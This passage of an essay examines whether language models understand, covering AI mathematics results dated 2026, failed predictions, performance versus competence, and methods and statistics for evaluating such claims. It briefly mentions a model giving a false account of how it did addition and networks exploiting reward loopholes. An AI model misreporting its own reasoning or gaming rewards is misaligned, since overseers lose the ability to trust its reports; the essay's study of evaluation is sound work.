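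ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. People could finish all the games, while the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. An adapted setup could supply part of the ability, for instance by organising what the model has learned from earlier moves, so the standard scores are better evidence about the models themselves. Those scores are very hard to reconcile with the idea that models only look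 up stored solutions.

### Who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Hofstadter had overestimated what winning at chess requires, whereas sceptics usually underestimate what programs can do.

He was unimpressed by language models for a long time. In June 2022 he published examples in The Economist of GPT-3's answers to absurd questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. A year later, in an interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that recent systems had made some of his core beliefs collapse. He had thought that computers were centuries away from rivalling human thought, and that deep thinking needed a system full of feedback loops. It shook him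 that a network through which signals pass in one direction could come so close. (Each token a model writes does become part of its next input, so the process as a whole has a loop of sorts.)

Hofstadter only partly changed his mind. In July 2023, shortly after the interview, he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was hollow and nothing like him. But he had given up a theory about which kinds of machine could think, for reasons that didn't depend on any single test.

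Some mathematicians have also changed their views. The Indian Express columnist, a mathematician, admits assuming three years earlier that language models could retrieve information but not do original mathematics. In December 2025 the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that AI had a long way to go before it could produce checkable proofs in her research area, according to 科學人 (2025), the Taiwanese edition of Scientific American. The Riemann proof makes her assessment harder to believe, though it comes from a different area of mathematics.

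Marcus has not changed his mind about language models. He argues that the successes vindicate his decades-old recommendation to combine neural networks with symbolic tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers. His argument fits AlphaProof and the Riemann proof quite well, but it fits the 2025 Olympiad models badly because they wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object instead to what people infer from the results. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should give people insight and that 17 million lines of code do not.

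### The record

People remember bold predictions that failed better than cautious ones that came true, so this table is not a fair sample of claims about AI. The last column gives the number of years between each claim and the result beside it.

| Claim | Date | Result | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter: a program that beats everyone at chess will have general intelligence | 1979 | Deep Blue, a specialised chess machine, beats the world champion (1997) | 18 |
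| Chollet: deep learning can't turn a product description into code | July 2017 | Codex writes short functions (July 2021); agents write a compiler, with flaws (early 2026) | 4; about 8.5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 40% on MATH would take about 10^35 weights | March 2021 | Minerva scores 50.3% with 5.4 × 10^11 (June 2022) | 1.3 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | August 2021 | Minerva scores 50.3% (June 2022) | 0.8 |
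| Christiano: 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | February 2022 | Two general models reach gold standard (July 2025) | 3.4 |
| Marcus: in 2029, no AI will turn arbitrary proofs into checkable form | May 2022 | Claude does it for Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | 4.3 |
| Chollet: language models can't adapt to new puzzles without added search | June 2024 | o3 scores 75.7% on ARC (December 2024) | 0.5 |
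| Tao: the hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years | November 2024 | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the later Tier 4 (September 2026) | 1.8 |
| Cotra: time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) | 0.8 |
| Cotra: more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) | 0.7 |
| Tao: people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050 | October 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove it (November 2026) | 0.1 |

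## Whether the failed predictions are evidence of understanding

In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes said that the Millennium Prize problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. AI systems have now helped to solve two of them. Defenders of language models often draw a conclusion from such cases. Critics said that a task needs understanding, and that a system which only predicts text can't have any. A language model has now done the task, so it must understand. The argument is easier to assess as four statements that can't all be true:

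1. Any system that does task T understands.
2. A system that only predicts text doesn't understand.
3. This system only predicts text.
4. This system has done T.

Critics can reject the first statement and say that T never needed understanding, reject the second and accept that a text predictor understands, or reject the third and say that the system was more than a text predictor. The last statement also needs checking, because a model may have only looked up the answer, as GPT-5 did with ten Erdős problems.

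How much a success should count depends on how likely it was without understanding. If U is the hypothesis that the system understands, Bayes' rule gives

odds of U afterwards = odds of U before × P(T | U) / P(T | not U).

Suppose a critic thinks that a system that understands meaning has a 50% chance of doing a certain task, and that a system that doesn't has a 1% chance. If a system does the task, the critic's odds that it understands should increase by a factor of 50. If the critic afterwards raises the 1% to 40%, the same success increases the odds by a factor of only 1.25. Arguments about moving the goalposts are mostly about when a critic may revise an estimate in this way.

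### Dropping a test once a machine has passed it

Hofstadter changed his view of chess in this way. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." According to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping wings.

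The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it by defining AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. If critics always respond this way, no success by a machine can count as evidence against their view. But *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that people may also revise their tests because they have learned more about what intelligence is.

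One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the critic can show what is wrong with the test without mentioning that a machine passed it. A good reason for dropping a test would have been a good reason before the machine passed, even if nobody had thought of it then.

Chess meets this standard. Deep Blue chose brilliant moves, but Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it couldn't answer elementary questions about the game, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Any person who played that well could answer both, so playing well is good evidence of wider knowledge in a person, but it wasn't in Deep Blue.

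Other people gave a worse reason, which was that Deep Blue's brute-force search was entirely unlike Kasparov's thinking. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* describes how tempting commentators found this claim. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be called intelligent, but not that its "blind" search was the problem. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves. A grandmaster might choose a move by comparing the position with 10,000 remembered ones, and we would call it insight because the grandmaster isn't aware of the comparisons. If blind steps ruled out intelligence, no machine that anyone can explain could be intelligent, however well it performed.

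Current chatbots don't have the defect that Davis found in Deep Blue. They can explain why a bishop stays on squares of one colour and then switch to discussing poetry, as Hofstadter imagined a champion chess program would. So a critic who now says that mathematics never needed understanding has to give a different reason for saying so.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, arguing that once developers optimise for a test, the score increasingly measures the optimisation. That is a fair reason to be careful about a high score on FrontierMath, whoever gets it. The argument is weaker for an open conjecture, because no one has an answer key to train on.

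Another possible reason is that a fast machine can try far more ideas than a person. In August 2026, Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved by finding counterexamples. That would make sense if the models were mainly good at searching through possible constructions. But Gowers added that they could also prove difficult statements, and the pattern has since weakened because the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true.

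Gowers also leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he admits that language models now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights. This shows that a machine needn't find proofs the way people do, but it may still need understanding, unless understanding has to work the human way.

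Defenders should meet the same standard when they explain away a failure. Lawsen's objection to Apple's river-crossing puzzles meets it, since anyone can check that some of them have no solution, but answering every failure by saying the next model will do better does not.

### What training, tools and people contributed

Critics have a good case that the successful systems behind the recent results were more than text predictors. The Navier-Stokes solution, for example, took 88 hours and involved thousands of AI agents working in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

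| Result | Trained only to predict text? | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 adds two-digit numbers (2020) | Yes | Solved examples in the prompt raised its score |
| Minerva scores 50.3% on MATH (2022) | Yes | A vote among its own answers |
| Two models reach Olympiad gold standard (2025) | No | They worked in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker |
| Navier-Stokes problem (2026) | No | Thousands of agents |
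| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | No | A mathematician and a proof checker |

The objection is partly right. The results from GPT-3 and Minerva count against predictions about what pure language models could do, but the later results are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. None of the five results affects Bender and Koller's principle about the link between words and things, because a system can add numbers or prove theorems without knowing which fruit "coconut" refers to.

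But if proving the Riemann hypothesis requires understanding, and a post-trained model with a proof checker proved it, then that larger system understands. Critics who say the system was more than a text predictor can keep their claim about text predictors, but they don't always notice that they give up the claim that current AI systems understand nothing. To keep both claims, they must also say that the proof didn't require understanding, or that only the mathematician had it.

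The proof checker is an unlikely source of the understanding. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but something else has to propose it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are

50^100 ≈ 10^170

strings of just 100 symbols, so nobody could find a long proof by checking random strings. Lean also works purely by form, much like the man in Searle's room. If training with a proof checker helps a model grasp mathematics, the extra ingredient is only a signal that a string of symbols follows the rules, much like the unit tests for which Bender and Koller made an exception.

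The human contribution varies widely. In The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, Gowers says he gave the model open problems about sums of whole numbers and contributed no mathematics himself. One problem built on work by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, who had proved an exponential bound. Rajagopal considered the model's first improvement routine. The model then reduced the bound to a polynomial, using a key idea that he called "completely original" as far as he could tell. The model relied heavily on his methods, but mathematicians also rely on one another's methods.

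On an ability-based account of understanding, this is direct evidence that the system understands some mathematics, especially since it can also answer questions about many other subjects. On a model-based account, this is only indirect evidence.

When Bender debated the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck in March 2025, neither relied on test scores. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bubeck argued that models understand, but said benchmarks can't show this and people have to judge it by probing a system in conversation. Bender said that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that developers mustn't hide the data needed to check it. Bubeck had led a 2023 paper claiming to find "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that people largely agreed about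 what that model had done but disagreed about whether this counted as general intelligence.

### Proofs that give people no insight

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Riemann proof is the achievement it seems to be. In their view, mathematicians value proofs because they let people check a claim without taking anyone's word for it. People have been able to do this because proofs contained ideas that experts could grasp and share. If only a computer can follow a proof, mathematicians who trust the computer can be certain of the result, but the proof doesn't give them ideas they can grasp.

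David Hilbert's definition of a proof is much less demanding. It requires a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements, and the Riemann proof clearly qualifies. But *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) points out that mathematicians adopted Hilbert's definition without writing their own papers that way.

Human proofs can also fail to give anyone full insight. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that a community can still share the work of understanding such a proof, which nobody has yet done with 17 million lines of Lean.

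Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had found new methods, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that companies racing to announce solutions will damage that process. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

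William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians' success depends on helping people to understand mathematics. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, cites him to show that understanding isn't "a consolation prize" invented for humans. Thurston's reason had nothing to do with language models, so his argument answers the suspicion that mathematicians are stressing the limits of problem-solving only because machines are becoming good at it. Gowers didn't sign the statement, partly because he thinks it ranks understanding too firmly above problem-solving. For many mathematicians, he writes, solving problems is the main aim and understanding a means to it.

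All these people are talking about human understanding. Suppose an alien mathematician had written the same 17 million lines, understanding every step, and then left without explaining them. De Toffoli and Duede would have the same complaint, and the medallists would still want people to spend years digesting the proof. A machine that understood nothing could also, in principle, print a short proof that gave every reader insight. So the fact that people don't understand the Riemann proof is almost no evidence about whether Claude does.

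The way models write up their proofs is slightly better evidence. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that models dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most interesting ones, and Idrissi has the same experience. An author who knew which step was difficult would usually slow down there. But some excellent mathematicians are hard to follow too. As a young man, Tao covered a page by Jean Bourgain in frustrated notes, which he reproduces, and he says he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

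Another question is whose ideas the proofs contain. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a new idea from a language model. He supports this with a related result about fluids by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, for which Buckmaster gave much of the credit to ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen's argument is close to Gopnik's view of models as cultural technologies. It explains where a model's material comes from, but it can't show that the model adds no understanding of its own, because a human mathematician's training has much the same source.

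### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Most of the failed predictions in the record underestimated AI, but a list of optimistic forecasts would look just as bad. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years. Simon was also wrong about the method, and later said he hadn't realised that brute force would bring computers level with people.

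Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. He adds that Simon expected people to keep their economic advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face service. The forecast was still badly wrong. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by about 1978.

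Memorable quotations also distort the record of optimistic predictions. A 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Armstrong and Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts.

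In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised early AI, saw its problems more clearly than its founders did. They also recommend extracting testable predictions from philosophical arguments, even Searle's, by asking what the intuition behind the argument would lead us to expect. If such a prediction fails, that counts against the intuition but may not refute the argument. Many of the recent failed predictions are of this kind. They are better evidence that people can't tell in advance which tasks require understanding than that any model understands.

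People are also quick to see understanding in a machine. Many ELIZA users believed it understood them even after Weizenbaum had explained how simple it was. Experts make the same judgment. When Deep Blue turned down a move that offered an immediate advantage, Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger", though Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* reports that nothing in its code resembled human thought. Rajagopal's opinion of ChatGPT's idea is better founded, because he was judging a piece of mathematics and not whether ChatGPT understood it.

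Reports of today's successes need a similar correction. Tao warns that companies announce what worked and often don't disclose the failures, the number of attempts, the cost or the human help. He points to First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. In its second batch, experts marked answers from four AI systems that used models available in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

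That 70% counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems passed on it. Their average could be anywhere from 17.5%, if only one system passed on each of the seven problems (7 passes in 40 attempts), to 70%, if all four passed on all seven. Even the lower figure is hard to explain as retrieval, since the solutions weren't available to retrieve.

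## How to judge a claim that a model understands

First Proof used solutions that nobody had posted online, which guards against one way a score can mislead. Other ways need other checks. The order of the checks matters, because people who decide what a result means only after seeing it can usually make it fit their view. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot understands tenancy agreements.

### Fix the claim before testing it

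Testers first have to choose a sense of "understand" and name the system they are testing. On an ability-based account, the chatbot has to answer reliably about agreements it hasn't seen. On a model-based account, it also has to keep track internally of who owes what to whom. The system could be a language model on its own or one that looks up the law on the web. Chen and colleagues add that some products presented as a single model pass questions to several models, so testers may not know which one answered. Testers should at least record the product's version, its settings, its tools and the date.

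A claim should also cover only the subject tested. If every question was about flats in England, the result doesn't apply to shops in Scotland. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim until it fits the evidence. They point out that a law student who scores high on the bar exam usually has other knowledge and experience, but a score in the top 10% doesn't show that GPT-4 has them too. Claims often become too broad after the results are in, when a headline presents a test of a product with web search as a finding about what language models understand.

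Next, the testers should say what would count against the claim. Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Some people suspected his trainer of giving him the answers, but Hans could perform without him, and an investigation in 1904 declared the horse's abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with questioners whose faces Hans couldn't see. A horse that could count should have passed both tests, but Hans failed them. He had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

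The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, uses this story to argue that tests of AI need more control experiments like Pfungst's. Testers of the chatbot could list ways to get right answers without following the agreement, such as always siding with the tenant, and write questions on which each method fails. Sceptics who think the chatbot only matches patterns should likewise name a task that a pattern matcher would fail, as Zimmerman and colleagues did with their invented languages. The step is worthless if either side picks a test it can't lose, as when a defender would be swayed only by total failure or a critic demands perfection.

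### New questions, changed in two ways

The questions have to be new to the model. The most direct check is to search its training text for copies, but companies rarely release that text, so testers usually write fresh questions or use ones published after the training ended. Even then, a model may piece together an answer from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". For example, a new question about an ordinary dispute over a deposit may differ from earlier ones only in its details. Questions also stop being new if the company trains later models on what testers type in.

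Testers should vary the wording and the structure separately. Renaming the tenant and reordering the clauses in an agreement changes the wording but not the right answer. Replacing "the tenant gave notice" with "the landlord gave notice" changes only one word, but it may reverse the answer. A model that relies on the wording may change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second, and be wrong both times. If testers change both at once and the score falls, they won't know which change caused it.

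Changing a test can add a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. A 2023 study found that GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tried versions with a scrambled alphabet. People solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT models did much worse. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the original researchers' reply that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which these models did badly unless they could run code. One way to test whether the difficulty is the counting or the analogy is to ask a model only which letter follows which in the scrambled alphabet.

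### Success without the ability, and failure despite it

The argument about alphabets concerns the difference between performance and competence. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is the ability that a test is meant to reveal. A student can pass a test by cheating, or panic and fail it despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models are alert to the possibility that a model will succeed without competence, but tend to forget that a competent model can fail.

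The form of a question can make a model do worse on a test. Hu and Frank tested whether models ranked "every child has studied" above "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Judging sentences is an extra task, and a model can fail at it even if its predictions follow the grammar.

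Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a text internally for a varying number of rounds before it answers. In one test, someone was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and the model had to fill the gap in a sentence saying that the person needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so a tester who stopped early would have underestimated it.

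In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy alone can overstate or understate a model's grasp of abstract ideas. They gave models 480 simple puzzles in the style of ARC and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the puzzles came as text, with numbers standing for colours, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of them, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 got it by listing the numbers that occurred least often and taking the second smallest, a method that could fail if the colours were numbered differently.

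When the models received pictures instead, o3's score fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it evidently sometimes found the rule and then applied it incorrectly. The models had particular trouble working out the size of a grid from a picture.

A stated rule doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, as Claude's false account of its own addition shows. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules more than 90% of the time. That is decent evidence that the models used those rules, though a model could also generate a rule to fit an answer it had already produced. The comparison with people is rougher, because about 19% of the rules for people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify.

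### A fair comparison with people

A model's failure is easier to interpret if people have taken the same test under the same conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models may have learned something from the examples, as the people may have from their training.

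Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes his general approach from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so they may know this and just have poor control of their hands. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. As an example of giving people the machine's limits, image-recognition networks had given some meaningless patterns seemingly bizarre labels, such as "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

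A fair test can also confirm a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar. Nine image networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found nothing unfair in the test that would explain their poor results.

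Researchers also need to measure how well people do rather than assume it. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Critics say that neural networks are opaque and exploit loopholes in how they are rewarded, and Buckner answers that the same is true of people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies his warning to grammar, where researchers may demand near-perfect scores from models but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

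Buckner's point doesn't settle how good a system has to be for a particular job. Many tenants misread their agreements, so a chatbot that sometimes misreads them might still understand them as well as an ordinary reader. But if the chatbot will replace a solicitor, testers should compare it with solicitors. They might reasonably demand more from it than from any one solicitor, since it could give thousands of tenants the same wrong advice.

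### Causes and errors

A test covers a limited number of questions, and knowing how a system gets its answers helps to predict how it will handle others. Researchers with access to the model can look for internal activity that represents who owes what to whom, and check it against Millière and Buckner's three conditions for representation. They shouldn't dismiss a method just because people don't use it, a mistake Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A general method of adding is still a method of adding, even if no person would think of it. Claude's rule for the middle colour should therefore be criticised for depending on an arbitrary numbering, not for being unlike a person's.

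A model may also have a general method without always using it. Researchers studied small transformers that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One had developed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. Finding the method showed that the network could use it, but not how often it would.

When nobody can inspect a model's inner workings, its errors are often the best clue to how it reaches its answers. Two chatbots that answer questions about rental agreements might both score 60%, one making mistakes at random and the other whenever the landlord broke the agreement, and a tenant would need to know which was which. Melanie Mitchell mentions a study in which GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer, apparently because it was trained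 to predict text. But a pattern in 20 errors can easily be a coincidence, so testers should check it on new questions.

### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 90% of 200 published questions about tenancy agreements, but only 60% after the testers rewrite each question. Suppose also that people tested under the same conditions go from 90% to 85%. The chatbot's score drops by 30 percentage points, and the people's score drops by 5.

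Scores vary by chance, depending on which questions are in the test. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score of p on n questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 50% on the 164 programming problems first used for Codex, where the standard error is about 4 percentage points. If we treat the chatbot's two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

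√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.0406.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The drop is therefore 30 points, with an interval from 22 to 38.

People's scores fell by 5 points, so the chatbot's excess drop is 25 points. If each human score also comes from 200 independent answers, the standard error of the human drop is about 0.0330, and that of the excess is

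√(0.0406² + 0.0330²) ≈ 0.052.

The interval for the excess is about 15 to 35 points. The human drop could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the chatbot and the people almost certainly isn't.

The testers can be more precise by comparing each rewritten question with its original. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this question-by-question comparison for two models, and it also works for two versions of a test. If the chatbot never got a rewritten question right after getting the original wrong, the interval for its drop in score narrows to between 24 and 36 points.

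The interval could also be too narrow. If the 200 questions are about only 20 agreements, one confusing agreement could cause ten wrong answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because it uses several paraphrases of each question, and it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the chatbot's standard error were 60% too small, the correct one would be 2.5 times as large, and the interval for the chatbot's drop would be 10 to 50 points, still above zero.

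These calculations don't explain the drop. To do that, the testers need to work out what each explanation predicts about further tests:

| Explanation | What the testers should find next |
|---|---|
| The chatbot remembers the published questions | It scores about 60% on completely new questions in the original style |
| It relies on clues in the wording | It scores about 90% on new questions that keep the clues, and does worst where a clue points to the wrong answer |
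| The rewriting added an unrelated difficulty, such as longer sentences | Its score recovers when the testers remove the difficulty or give it examples and more time to reason |
| The rewriting made some questions ambiguous | People disagree about the questions that the chatbot gets wrong |
| It can handle only simple agreements | Its accuracy falls as agreements get more complicated, even in the original style |

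Several of these explanations could be true at once, but some can't explain much of the drop. Ambiguous questions should have lowered people's scores too, and those fell by only 5 points. Memory could explain the whole drop only if the chatbot remembered most of the published answers. Suppose it remembers the answers to a share r of the published questions, regardless of difficulty, and gets 60% of the rest right. Its score is then r + 0.6(1 − r), which equals 90% only if r is 75%. If it remembered only 10% of the answers, it would score 64%.

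### Agreeing on the test in advance

The next step would be to try the chatbot on new questions in the original style. A sceptic who suspects memorisation might predict a score below 70%, and a defender might predict one above 80%. They could agree that a score in between supports neither. If they publicly register their predictions and planned analysis, neither can choose a more convenient analysis later. They could also design the study together, so that they have to raise any objections to the questions before they see the results.

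Testers should also check their method. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a comparison between two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If their method regularly found a difference there, testers would know not to trust it.

Melanie Mitchell describes a 17-year dispute in psychology in which opponents kept testing explanations that earlier experiments had left open. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, critics noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that the critics' version had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, a replication in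 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

People who bet on a result have to agree on what would count as that result. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to follow complicated descriptions within three years. When Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought such mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world and would be extremely hard to fix.

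The terms of the bet, reprinted in Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, listed five descriptions. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern Branwen would decide.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got three of the images right. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Readers objected. Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI models, had ten people judge the images. Only the picture of a cat in a top hat clearly passed, and the judges split five to five on whether a llama had a bell on its tail. Alexander then agreed to wait before claiming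 he had won the bet.

Forecasters answering Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's Edwin Chen in 2023, but none did. DALL-E 3 got two of the five right. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected Alexander to win but asked how well the bet measured understanding of images. The scoring remained a matter of opinion. After the bet had ended, Alexander gave Imagen 3's pictures from December 2024 three out of five, while the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* had given the model four. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won.

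The terms allowed for a lot of luck. A model that drew a scene correctly only one time in five would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one of ten images right. Luck didn't decide the outcome, because GPT-4o got every description right on the first try. But the descriptions had been public for three years, which is a more serious weakness. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but not that success on five well-known descriptions shows a general ability. He found half a dozen new failures in under an hour. For example, GPT-4o failed four times to draw a group that included a one-armed person and a bear with three heads.

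Alexander had also found a harder description that GPT-4o got wrong. He compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, which would make the error a failure of performance. Marcus blamed limits inherent in language models, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That prediction would be more useful with specific terms, since "easy" could mean an hour's search or a week's. In a better bet, the two sides would agree on a way to generate descriptions, have a neutral person produce new ones on the day of the test, and measure the share of images that were correct.

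### Disagreements that no test can settle

Alexander and Vitor could bet because they disagreed about what pictures a model would draw. Alexander also thinks that real understanding is only matching deeper patterns. Someone could agree with him about every picture a model will ever draw, leaving nothing to bet on, and still deny that the model understands anything. One way to recognise a dispute like this is to describe some experiments, including ones that look inside the model, and ask both sides what results they expect. If they always expect the same results, they disagree about what the results mean or what to call them. If one side hasn't said what it expects, as when a critic says only that a model "doesn't really reason", it's too early to tell.

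Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Each scientist uses a different one of the four accounts of understanding, so they would still disagree even if they agreed on every measurement. One of them asks whether the system experiences anxiety. There is no agreed way to find out, but this may be a question of fact rather than a dispute about a word, and a better theory of consciousness might one day settle it.

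Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a sense of "understand" to suit the purpose. Someone who uses a system as a tool may care mostly about how well it performs, while a scientist who hopes to learn from it may care more about how it works internally. Someone who wants a companion might care whether it has experiences. A tenant mainly needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong about agreements like theirs, and the testers can measure that even if they never settle whether it understands them.
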